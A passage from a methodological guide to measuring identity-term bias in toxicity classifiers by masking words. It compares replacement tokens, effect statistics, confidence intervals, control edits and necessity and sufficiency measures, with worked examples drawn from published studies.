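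Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found that BERT is too good at guessing. On three datasets, it restored the original word about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time, usually with high confidence. This distorts the result in a predictable way. If BERT gives the original word probability p, then

measured effect = (1 − p) × (original score − average score with the other words)

Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability p of 0.9, and the other possible replacements would lower the classifier's score by 0.50 on average. The measured effect is only 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.05. The actual method converts the scores to log-odds first, but a high p shrinks the effect there too. In the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the word's measured importance is close to zero whatever the classifier does. It stayed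 close to zero when Pham and colleagues replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random numbers.

Identity terms can be just as predictable. BERT would almost certainly restore "Black" in "Black Lives Matter", and probably "Muslim" in many comments about Ramadan. Input marginalization would then hide the classifier's reaction to the term in the comments most clearly about the group. Excluding the original word does not really solve this, because the remaining suggestions may all be so improbable that the text becomes strange again. Other methods use different generators. *UNMASK* checks each rewrite for the removed pattern, and Balkır and colleagues fill the gaps with a model trained on neutral text.

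Pham and colleagues also questioned the evidence in favour of input marginalization. Its inventors had replaced the words it ranked as most important with BERT's suggestions and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. This test favours a method that itself uses BERT's suggestions. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, importance scores based on deletion did better, but that test is equally biased towards deletion. They then used four other measures and found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion. Deletion scores also agreed more closely with the words that human readers had marked as important.

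Deletion probably works this well because losing one word does little harm. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifiers lost.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Reading comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the tokens deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

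Generated text did help when many words were removed at once. LIME, an explanation method that deletes about half of a text at a time, ranked words in film reviews slightly but consistently better when BERT filled the gaps, at least by measures that involve retraining the classifier. The rankings did not agree any better with human readers.

This is a good argument for plain deletion in masking tests that hide one or two words. But Pham and colleagues did not test toxicity classifiers or identity terms, and accuracy changes only when labels change. Deletion could shift a classifier's scores by 0.1 on every comment while changing few labels, and in a masking test that shift would look like an effect of the identity terms.

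Balkır and colleagues directly compared generated text with mask symbols as replacements, using explicitly hateful sentences about women and about Muslims. They hid the identity term, either alone or together with other words, and filled the gaps once with each kind of replacement. For six BERT classifiers, they estimated the term's necessity, which is how often the prediction changes when the term is changed. Necessity was lower with mask symbols in all 12 combinations of classifier and group. The average difference was 0.20, and in the most extreme case necessity was 0.54 with generated text and 0.19 with mask symbols.

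The ranking of the six classifiers hardly changed, however. For women it stayed the same apart from ties, and for Muslims only two nearly equal classifiers swapped places. Either replacement would work for comparing these classifiers, but the figure for any one of them depends as much on the replacement as on the classifier.

One likely reason for the gap is that the generator was trained on neutral text and so tended to make the sentences harmless. It also sometimes changed more than the group. Given a sentence that called a group "the dumbest people", it produced "I don't believe that American people are the dumbest people", which names another group and adds a negation. The generator was also slow, taking about six hours to write 66,120 variants of 120 sentences. Balkır and colleagues suggest using the mask symbol for a quick first pass and generated text for cases that need closer study.

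### General-purpose models

Hase, Pham, Balkır and their colleagues used fine-tuned classifiers in their experiments. Many people now prompt a general-purpose language model to classify text instead, and such a model may respond differently to a gap. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) compared two versions of Google's small language model Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on film reviews and the other trained to follow instructions and used as Google released it.

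The researchers replaced the 10% to 50% of tokens that mattered most to the prediction. A text counted as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the original reviews. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that were out-of-distribution. The ranges cover three methods of choosing the tokens and, for generated text, three generators.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
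| --- | --- | --- |
| Generated text | 0.4–2.0 | 1.3–10.9 |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3 | 19.9–81.4 |
| "Ignore" setting | 0–0.1 | 62.6–80.9 |
| Mask symbol | 0–0.5 | 93.3–98.5 |
| "Unknown word" symbol | 0.6–1.8 | 97.3–99.8 |

The mask symbol was one of the two best replacements for BERT and RoBERTa but nearly the worst for the instruction-tuned Gemma model, which was trained to predict the next word, not to fill gaps. The choice of replacement also affected how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked several methods of measuring word importance. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings agreed well only when they replaced words with generated text.

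The fine-tuned model's low figures are less reassuring than they look. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them as a sign of resilience, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of what normal text looks like. A model can assign an ordinary probability to a strange text and still classify it arbitrarily, which is the danger Hase and colleagues describe.

The high figures for the instruction-tuned model probably exaggerate the problem for masking tests, since hiding one identity term changes a comment much less than replacing up to half of its words. Today's much larger models may also handle placeholders better, because they have probably read many redacted documents. A tester can explain in the prompt that "[group]" stands for a group whose name is withheld. The original comment then needs the same prompt, because a difference in prompts would also affect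 the scores.

### Keeping the length the same

At each step of a language model's answer, the fairness method *COFT* compares the model's predictions for the next token with and without the identity terms in the prompt. Language models use the position of each token, and deleting a term changes the position of every later token, so *COFT* replaces a term of k tokens with k copies of the mask symbol. If "Latino" is one token, "Police stopped a Latino driver" becomes "Police stopped a □ driver". If "Middle Eastern" is two tokens, it becomes "□ □".

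A toxicity classifier gives one score for the whole text, so a masking test doesn't need the original and masked versions to line up token by token. Keeping their lengths equal still removes one unwanted difference, but the number of symbols then reveals the length of the hidden term. Language models tend to split rare words into several tokens, so a row of symbols could hint at a less common group.

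The *COFT* experiments also tried "a person" and "someone" as replacements, repeated where necessary to fill the space. The rate of toxic output fell to 44% of its usual level with the mask symbol, 47% with "a person" and 46% with "someone", so the choice of replacement evidently makes little difference to *COFT*. A classifier might still score the three masked versions of a comment differently, especially if repetition produces a phrase like "someone someone".

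A mask of any length can hide more than which group is mentioned. In *COFT*'s example, "The Jewish holiday begins at sundown", hiding "Jewish" makes it unclear which holiday is meant. In "Maria parked. She bought coffee", hiding the name makes it unclear who "she" is. *COFT* lets users exempt essential terms or add a hint after the symbol, such as "(a holiday)". In a masking test, exempting the term leaves nothing to compare, and a hint adds words that are not in the original.

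### What to report and what to vary

The tester should use at least two replacements with different weaknesses. For a BERT-based classifier, the mask symbol and a neutral noun are a reasonable pair. For a general-purpose model, a neutral noun and deletion are probably safer. Suppose the comment about the Muslims next door scores 0.70, and the masked version scores 0.35 with the mask symbol but 0.65 with "people". Most of the drop to 0.35 comes from the symbol, and the classifier reacts only slightly more to "Muslims" than to "people".

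A control helps testers interpret the size of an effect. Madsen and colleagues compare hiding supposedly important words with hiding random ones, and a tester can do the same by masking words like "parking" in the same comments. If that lowers the scores by 0.10 on average, an average mask effect of 0.12 for identity terms is weak evidence that those terms have a particular influence. The tester should also run the replacement through the classifier by itself, since even a placeholder can have a high score (IDENTITY scored 0.54 in one test). Developers can also repeat the test on copies of the classifier trained from different random starting points.

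A report on a masking test should give the exact replacement, including capital letters and the number of copies, and explain how the tester handled adjectives, plurals and articles. It should also say whether the classifier's training data contained the replacement. If a model generated the text, the report should name the model, say how often it restored the original term or named another group, and include some of the generated sentences.

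## From paired predictions to a measure

Let s be a text's original score and m its masked score, so that the mask effect is s − m. A test on 5,000 comments produces 5,000 of these differences, and the tester has to reduce them to a few numbers. The three basic statistics for n texts are:

signed mean effect = Σ (s − m) / n

mean absolute effect = Σ |s − m| / n

flip rate = (number of texts whose label changes) / n

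The signed mean shows whether the identity terms raise or lower scores on balance. The mean absolute effect shows how far scores move on average, regardless of direction. The flip rate shows how often masking would change what a site does with a comment. A high flip rate is usually a warning in masking tests, but it counts as success in *iFlip* (2026), a method for rewriting texts so that a classifier changes its label.

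Czarnowska and colleagues sorted 22 published fairness statistics into three families. Some compare groups in pairs, some measure the spread across all groups, and some compare each group with a common reference. The mask effect belongs to the third family, with the masked text as the reference.

### Statistics from swap tests

Masking tests can borrow from the statistics that researchers developed for swap tests. Garg and colleagues defined the counterfactual token fairness gap. For one text x, it is

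gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all versions x′

where f is the classifier's score and each x′ is the same text with a different identity term. The gap for a dataset is the average over its texts. Garg and colleagues used 35 terms and only texts of at most ten tokens, because substitutions in short texts more often make sense.

The paper's ordinary toxicity classifier had a gap of 0.140 on harmless forum comments and 0.241 on toxic ones. On template sentences, the gap was larger for harmless sentences (0.180) than for toxic ones (0.061). The templates put the whole insult in the surrounding words, so a toxic sentence stays toxic whichever group it names. In a real comment, the choice of group can be part of the insult, so some of the 0.241 gap may be appropriate.

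Prabhakaran and colleagues replaced pronouns with the names of public figures and defined four statistics:

- Score sensitivity, for one name: the average over all texts of the score with the name minus the score with the original pronoun.
- Score deviation: the standard deviation of a text's scores across all names, averaged over texts.
- Score range: a text's highest score minus its lowest, averaged over texts.
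- Label distance: 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, averaged over names. A is the set of texts that the classifier labels toxic with the pronoun, and B is the set that it labels toxic with the name.

One toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90. With other names in the same sentence, the score was 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. The range of these four scores is 0.21 and their standard deviation is about 0.08. The range tends to grow as the tester adds names, because each name can set a new maximum or minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for 10 names and 5.0 for 100. Two studies with lists of different lengths should therefore compare standard deviations rather than ranges.

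For the main experiment, in 2019, the researchers took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit, and the forums of the fitness site Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a third-person singular pronoun such as "he" or "she", and the sample was balanced between male and female pronouns. The names belonged to people whose Wikipedia pages attract many edits, which the researchers took as a sign of controversy.

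Across the four sources, the average score range for toxicity was 0.103 to 0.118, and the deviation was 0.022 to 0.025. Some names raised scores by more than 0.03 on average, while others lowered them by almost 0.02. A sentiment classifier had ranges about three and a half times as large, from 0.36 to 0.42, but its scores run from −1 to 1. As a share of the scale, its ranges were a little under twice those of the toxicity classifier.

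The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Prabhakaran and colleagues interpret this to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of the sentences labelled toxic could flip. This is approximate, because the denominator also includes sentences labelled toxic only with the name. If a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 comments with the pronoun and 100 with the name, and 80 are the same, then it flags 120 in at least one version and changes its label for 40. The label distance is therefore 40/120, or 0.33. However, only 20% of the comments flagged with the pronoun flip, and the flip rate over all comments is 4%.

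### A worked example

Garg and colleagues published their classifier's scores for five sentences of the form "Some people are …". They did not mask the last word, so the table uses two assumed masked scores, one low and one moderate.

| Term | Original score | Effect if the masked score is 0.10 | Effect if the masked score is 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Muslim | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
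| Jewish | 0.28 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Christian | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.26 |
| straight | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Signed mean | | 0.256 | 0.056 |
| Mean absolute | | 0.312 | 0.280 |

With a masked score of 0.10, "Jewish" appears to make the sentence more toxic, but with 0.30, it appears to make it very slightly less toxic. The classifier gives "Some people are Jewish" the same score in both cases, and only the reference score changes. That change also reduces the signed mean for the five terms by more than three quarters. The sign of a moderate mask effect is therefore reliable only if the replacement is a reliable reference.

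The differences between groups do not move at all. "Gay" is 0.70 above "Jewish" in both columns, and "Muslim" is 0.42 above "Christian".

### Why the masked score cancels

The reason is simple algebra. Let s(a) be the score of a sentence with term a, and s(b) the score of the same sentence with term b. If hiding either term leaves the same masked sentence, both have the masked score m, and

[s(a) − m] − [s(b) − m] = s(a) − s(b)

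The right-hand side is the effect of swapping b for a. The difference between two mask effects is therefore the swap effect, whatever the masked score is. Templates with a masked slot thus rank groups in the same order whichever replacement is used, and a swap test would give the same ranking. Masking adds a zero point, which shows whether a sentence with "Jewish" scores above or below one that names no group, but the zero point depends on the replacement.

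The cancellation requires the masked sentences to be identical. If the tester uses one mask symbol per token, a two-token term leaves a longer gap than a one-token term. Articles can differ too, since "a Muslim" and "an atheist" become "a □" and "an □". If a language model fills the gap, its replacements may differ even when the masked sentences match, unless the tester fills the gap once and uses the result for all groups.

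It also fails for absolute values. With a masked score of 0.30, the absolute effect is 0.16 for "Muslim" and 0.26 for "Christian", so "Christian" would rank as the more influential term. With a masked score of 0.10, the order is reversed.

Real comments about different groups have different surrounding words, so their masked scores don't cancel. They do something more useful:

difference in mean effects = difference in mean original scores − difference in mean masked scores

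If comments about Muslims score 0.40 on average and those about Christians 0.20, the raw gap is 0.20. If their masked versions score 0.30 and 0.15, the surrounding words account for 0.15 of the gap, and the mean mask effects, 0.10 and 0.05, differ by only 0.05. A replacement that shifts all masked scores by the same amount doesn't change this difference, but one that disrupts the comments about one group more than the others, for example because that group's name is usually an adjective, still distorts it.

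### Effects in opposite directions

Half the sum of the mean absolute effect and the signed mean is the part of the effect that raises scores, and half their difference is the part that lowers them. In the first column of the example, these are (0.312 + 0.256) / 2 = 0.284 and (0.312 − 0.256) / 2 = 0.028, so nearly all the effect is upward. In the second column, they are 0.168 and 0.112.

Statistics without a sign can also mislead a tester about which group is at a disadvantage. In the example, Garg and colleagues' gap for a single sentence, calculated over the other four terms, is 0.39 for "Muslim" and 0.405 for "Christian". The Christian sentence has the larger gap because its very low toxicity score is far from the high scores of the others. The gap correctly shows that the groups get unequal scores, but the tester needs the signed differences to see which group is at a disadvantage. Czarnowska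 and colleagues examined 15 statistics that work for more than two groups and found that only two have a sign.

Averaging over groups also hides effects. If a classifier has a mask effect of 0.50 for one term out of 50 and zero for the rest, the overall mean is 0.01. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group separately. They also warn against summing the differences for all groups without dividing by the number of groups, as Dixon and colleagues do in their influential statistic, because a longer list of terms then makes the same classifier look more biased.

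The direction of a flip also matters. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs each harmful item with a minimally edited harmless version, and counts both the pairs in which the prediction changes and those in which both predictions are correct. The difference between the two counts is the number of pairs that the model flips the wrong way. On harmless comments, where neither version should be labelled toxic, a tester can instead count flips from toxic to non-toxic after masking separately from flips in the other direction. Only the first kind are false positives that the identity term helped to cause.

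### Scores near 0 and 1

Scores near the ends of the scale have little room to move, a limit known as saturation. If a comment already scores 0.97 because of its insults, the group's name can add at most 0.03.

Log-odds remove this limit. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, used them to measure how strongly each part of an image supports a classifier's decision, following a method from 2008 by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. Applied to masking, their "weight of evidence" is

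weight of evidence = log₂[s / (1 − s)] − log₂[m / (1 − m)]

A value of 1 means that the identity term doubles the odds of "toxic", and a negative value means that the term lowers those odds. The next table shows three comments with the same mask effect.

| Original score | Masked score | Mask effect | Odds multiplied by | Weight of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
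| 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, also measure differences between groups in log-odds, using natural logarithms. They asked Claude 2.0 to make yes/no decisions about invented people and computed a score from its next-token probabilities, p(yes) / [p(yes) + p(no)]. A tester can use a general-purpose language model as a toxicity classifier and compute its score in the same way. Tamkin and colleagues note that a log-odds difference of 1.0 would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. It would raise a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98.

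Saturation probably does not explain everything. In the experiment by Prabhakaran and colleagues, the size of the change in a comment's toxicity score had a correlation of −0.48 with its original score, so names tended to matter less in more toxic comments. Saturation shrinks effects at both ends of the scale, so if most of these comments had low scores, as is likely for ordinary online comments, saturation alone should have made the effects grow with the original score. A better explanation may be that the classifier relies less on a name when the comment contains a clear insult.

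Log-odds also have a weakness, since they give great weight to changes that nobody would notice. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether the person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gendered words to female ones lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a shift that was consistent in direction and highly significant. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and the swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. Yang and colleagues rightly present this as a bias that flip rates nearly miss, but it also changes very few decisions, because a fall in log-odds from 15 to 14.5 leaves the probability above 0.99999.

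Scores of exactly 0 or 1, which a service may return after rounding, have infinite log-odds. Zintgraf and colleagues replace each probability p with (pN + 1) / (N + K), where N is the number of training examples and K the number of classes. With two classes, a score of 1 then has log-odds (base 2) of about 10 if N is 1,000, and about 17 if N is 100,000. The measured effect of a term in a saturated comment therefore depends mostly on the correction. Plain score differences are safer as the main statistic, with log-odds added for texts that score between, say, 0.01 and 0.99.

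### Thresholds

A comment flips at every threshold between its original and its masked score. The parking complaint, with scores of 0.71 and 0.32, flips at any threshold above 0.32 and up to 0.71. This range covers 39% of the scale, which matches the comment's absolute mask effect of 0.39. The flip rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1 therefore equals the mean absolute effect.

The mean absolute effect describes all thresholds together, while the flip rate describes the one that a site uses. The two can differ widely. For the five sentences in the worked example with a masked score of 0.10, the mean absolute effect is 0.312, while the flip rate is 40% at a threshold of 0.05, 60% at 0.2, 20% at 0.5 and zero at 0.99. At 0.05, masking changes the "Christian" and "straight" sentences from non-toxic to toxic. At 0.2 and 0.5, all flips are from toxic to non-toxic.

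A low flip rate may mean only that few comments score near the threshold. If the site lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, masking may flip the labels of many more comments, even though the classifier and the mask effects are the same. Testers who don't know which threshold a site uses can plot the flip rate against the threshold, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did with the label distance. The label distance was still high at high thresholds, even though the effects were smaller in toxic comments, probably because the classifier labels few comments toxic at those thresholds and each changed label is a larger share of them.

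### How certain is the number?

The comments in a test are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different result. The tester can use the bootstrap to estimate how much the result would vary. A program draws n comments at random with replacement from the n in the test, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results forms a 95% confidence interval.

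Wang and Song did this 2,000 times for their swap test on 325 hateful templates. Changing the group changed Hy4 Preview's label in 10.5% of the templates, with an interval from 7.4% to 13.8%. It changed MiniMax M3.1 Flash's label in 0.9%, or three templates, with an interval from 0.0% to 2.2%. The intervals don't overlap, so Hy4 Preview is clearly less consistent.

Their program drew whole templates, each with all seven of its versions. This matters because versions of one template resemble each other. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases for the same reason, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors in clustered data. If there are 30 templates with 50 identity terms each, and the mask effects within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the variance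 of the mean is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7 times what it would be for 1,500 independent sentences. The correct interval is therefore about four times as wide. With real comments, the cluster might be a discussion thread or an author.

Resampling templates shows how much the result depends on which of the existing templates were included, but not how it would change if the templates were worded differently. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates from the test set that Jigsaw uses for Perspective and wrote 43 new versions with much the same meaning. For example, "[NAME] is a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]" became "[NAME] can be described as a/an [ADJ] [IDENTITY]". With the new versions, the summed differences in false positive rates for a toxicity classifier based on RoBERTa fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, while the summed differences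 in false negative rates rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77.

The original five templates produced about 75,700 sentences, 72,000 of them from a single template. A bootstrap over sentences would have given a very narrow interval, even though changing a verb could move the estimate by a quarter. A bootstrap over only five templates isn't reliable either, and the only remedy is to write more templates. A tester can also leave out one template at a time and check whether the conclusion holds, as *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) does in addition to resampling.

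Prompted language models can also give different answers to the same text, even when the temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency medicine, therefore sent each of 500 case descriptions to Gemini-3-Flash twice at temperature zero and used the rate of changed answers as a noise floor. A flip rate from masking is weak evidence that the identity term matters unless it is well above this floor.

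The alternative is to run each version several times. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) mask words in prompts with underscores to find which ones lead a language model to produce outputs such as toxic text. They generate 10 outputs per prompt for most purposes, but 100 for toxicity, because a prompt may produce toxic text only 3% or 4% of the time. Users can compare either average scores or the proportion of outputs above a threshold. For a moderation classifier, the proportion is probably the better choice, since a site acts on labels.

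Ten runs per version are rarely enough to measure the mask effect reliably for a single comment. If a model labels the original toxic in seven of ten runs and the masked version toxic in four of ten, the mask effect is 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.21. Over hundreds of comments, such errors mostly cancel in the signed mean but not in the mean absolute effect, which is above zero even for pure noise. If random variation gives the mask effects a standard deviation of 0.10, their mean absolute value will be about 0.08 even when identity terms have no influence on the model's labels.

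### Masking other words as a control

Classifiers also react to edits that have nothing to do with identity. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9%. When they instead paraphrased one sentence per question, the model changed its answer in 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without this comparison, the first result would look like a serious gender bias.

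The control edit has to change about as much text as the mask does. When Yang and colleagues used paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens, the small language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed about 6% of its answers on whether patients could treat themselves at home. When the paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens, it changed 14% of its answers. A one-word mask therefore needs a one-word control, because comparing it with a much larger edit will make the identity term seem to have little influence.

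When a masking test uses another word from the same comment as its control, that word should have the same number of tokens and the same grammatical role as the identity term, and the replacement should be the same. For "Muslims", a noun for people such as "teachers" is better than a verb. Negations and insults make poor controls, because hiding them changes what the comment says. Short comments may contain no suitable word, while in longer ones the tester can mask several words in turn and average the results. With c as the score of the text with the control word masked,

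excess effect = average of [(s − m) − (s − c)] = average of (c − m)

The original score cancels out, so the tester is comparing two texts with equally large gaps, one that still names the group and one that doesn't. An unfamiliar mask symbol should therefore affect both scores similarly. If the complaint about the Muslims next door scores 0.70, falls to 0.35 when "Muslims" is masked and to 0.60 when a control word is masked, the excess effect is 0.25. For a confidence interval, each bootstrap draw should keep a comment's mask effect and control effect together, as Yang and colleagues do with their paired edits, because drawing them separately makes the interval needlessly wide.

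Such controls have overturned published findings. An earlier study had concluded from 100 case descriptions that language models' advice to patients was sensitive to gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues repeated it on two Llama models with matched paraphrases as controls, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for a style change that added expressive language. Removing all gender markers, the edit most like masking, had no significant effect on any question for either model. Comparing the edits only with the models' random variation would not have been enough, because 12 of the 14 combinations of edit, question and model that exceeded random variation did not exceed the effect of the paraphrases.

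Yang and colleagues also repeated the test by Tamkin and colleagues on the larger Llama model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, and the other three racial groups gained at least 0.69. None of these effects was significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing, and they concluded that the demographic signal was indistinguishable from the response to a paraphrase of the same size. That conclusion goes a little too far, because their tests here compared only how much the outputs changed, not in which direction. Averaging over many cases tends to cancel random changes from paraphrasing but not a consistent advantage for one group.

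Comparing only the average size of mask effects can miss a consistent shift in one direction. Suppose control words produce random mask effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10, and identity terms produce the same random effects plus a constant 0.05. The mean absolute effect is 0.080 for the control words and 0.090 for the identity terms, a difference of only 0.01, while the signed means differ by the full 0.05. A tester should make both comparisons and treat a consistent direction as evidence even when the average size of the change is close to that of the control words.

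Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 50 identity terms and the usual 5% significance level, two or three terms will appear to have an effect by chance. Yang and colleagues divide the significance level by the number of tests, so with 12 tests, each p-value has to be below about 0.004. A very low p-value doesn't mean an effect is large. Czarnowska and colleagues found that nationality had the smallest effects of the seven attributes they tested, yet for one of their sentiment classifiers, the differences between nationalities had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴.

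When a controlled test finds no effect, the tester should check that the test could have detected one. Yang and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct "Is this patient male?" before and after swapping the gendered words, and the answer changed in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than with paraphrases. In a masking test on a prompted model, the tester can ask the model whether the comment mentions Muslims and confirm that masking changes the answer. For a toxicity classifier that only returns scores, the tester can mask the insults in abusive comments and confirm that the scores change.

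## Necessity and sufficiency of an identity term

An identity term is necessary for a classifier's prediction to the extent that changing the term changes the prediction, and sufficient to the extent that the term produces the prediction whatever the other words are. Balkır and colleagues measured the two separately. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have high necessity for a prediction of hate speech, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hate speech either.

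Masking only the term measures its necessity. The table shows what this leaves out, using four imaginary classifiers that each follow one simple rule. All four flag "I hate women".

| The classifier flags every text that contains | Necessity of "women" | Sufficiency of "women" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both "hate" and "women" | 1 | 0 |
| "women" | 1 | 1 |
| "hate" or "women" | 0 | 1 |
| "hate" | 0 | 0 |

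Masking "women" changes the label for the best of the four classifiers, which flags text containing both "women" and "hate", and also for the plainly unfair one, which flags every mention of women. It doesn't change the label for the classifier that flags either word or the one that flags only "hate". The test therefore can't distinguish between the classifiers in either pair.

Harmless texts are more informative. Only two classifiers flag "Women vote", the two with a sufficiency of 1, and masking "Women" changes the label for both. So when the surrounding words are neutral, a mask effect comes close to measuring sufficiency.

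There is some evidence that a classifier catches less hate speech without the name of the targeted group. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* removed 25 identity terms from all training and test texts. The share of hateful posts that a BERT classifier caught on the social network Gab fell from 67% to 60%, while its accuracy on harmless New York Times articles rose from 78% to 90%. The loss is plausible but not certain, because results varied widely across ten training runs and the share caught rose slightly on data from Stormfront.

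### The two formulas

Let f be the classifier's label, a the identity term, and a′ something else in its place. Let y stand for "hateful" and y′ for "not hateful", and let c be a text similar to the one under test. Then

necessity = P( f(c with a′) = y′, given that c contains a and f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with a) = y, given that c contains a′ and f(c) = y′ )

The necessity test removes the term from texts that the classifier flags, while the sufficiency test adds the term to texts that lack it and that the classifier does not flag.

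Both definitions go back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of Alice, who took an aspirin and has no headache. The aspirin's necessity is the probability that she would have a headache if she had not taken it. Its sufficiency is the probability that an aspirin would have prevented the headache of somebody who has one and took nothing.

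Watson and colleagues also define their own measures under the same names. Their sufficiency is the share of texts with the term that the classifier flags, and their necessity is the share of flagged texts that contain the term. Suppose a tester has 50 pairs of texts, with and without "Muslims". The classifier flags 30 of the texts with the term. For 10 of those 30, it also flags the version without the term, and it flags no other texts. By Watson and colleagues' definitions, sufficiency is 30/50, or 0.60, and necessity is 30/40, or 0.75. By the formulas above, sufficiency is 20/40, or 0.50, and necessity is 20/30, or 0.67. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same definitions.

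### How Balkır and colleagues estimate them

A tester cannot collect every text similar to "I hate women", so Balkır and colleagues generate variants of the sentence:

1. A program picks random subsets of its words. For necessity, every subset includes "women". For sufficiency, every subset leaves "women" out.
2. It masks the words in the subset and treats neighbouring masked words as one gap.
3. A version of the language model GPT-2 fills each gap with one to seven tokens.
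4. The classifier labels each variant.
5. The program takes a weighted average of the results. If a sentence has n words and k of them have changed, the variant's weight is 1/k for necessity and 1/(n − k) for sufficiency.

They generated about 100 variants per word for each measure. The next table works through a much smaller invented case.

| Measure | Variant | Words changed | Weight | Flagged? |
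| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessity | I hate surprises | 1 | 1 | No |
| Necessity | I hate American people | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Necessity | I like surprises | 2 | 1/2 | No |
| Sufficiency | I respect women | 1 | 1/2 | No |
| Sufficiency | They hate women | 1 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Sufficiency | This book is about women | 2 | 1 | No |

Necessity is the weighted share of variants that the classifier no longer flags, (1 + 1/2) / (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 0.60. Sufficiency is the weighted share that it still flags, (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 0.25. The actual method also subtracts a baseline prediction, assumed to be zero here, from the sufficiency figure.

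Variants that isolate the term get higher weights. "I hate surprises" counts fully towards necessity because only the term changes. "I like surprises" counts for less because the new label may be due to the missing "hate". A plain masking test uses only the variants with k = 1.

GPT-2 had first been fine-tuned on 130,430 texts that human readers had labelled as harmless. This matters most for sufficiency, because a generator also trained on abusive texts might respond to "Muslims" by filling the gap with an insult. The classifier would be right to flag the result, but the term would look sufficient even though the insult caused the flag.

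To save time, the program skips the conditions in the formulas, such as the requirement that sufficiency start from texts that the classifier does not flag. "They hate women" therefore counts towards sufficiency although it is still hateful. Even a perfect classifier would score above zero, by an amount that nobody knows exactly, so the figures are better for comparing classifiers and groups than for judging one classifier alone.

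### Six classifiers and two groups

Balkır and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on three datasets, two from Twitter and one from Reddit. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to flag only hate speech and another to flag any abuse. They took their test sentences from HateCheck, a collection of short hand-written templates with a slot for the group. They estimated necessity and sufficiency on 60 explicitly hateful sentences per group, such as "[group] are disgusting", leaving out those that a classifier had missed. They then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged 45 neutral or positive sentences about the same group, such as "I live with two [group]".

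| Training data and label | Women: necessity | Women: sufficiency | Women: wrongly flagged | Muslims: necessity | Muslims: sufficiency | Muslims: wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founta2018, hate | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta2018, abuse | 0.54 | 0.34 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson2017, hate | 0.58 | 0.21 | 2% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson2017, abuse | 0.82 | 0.43 | 31% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
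| Vidgen2021, hate | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% | 0.97 | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen2021, abuse | 0.82 | 0.64 | 42% | 0.82 | 0.88 | 96% |

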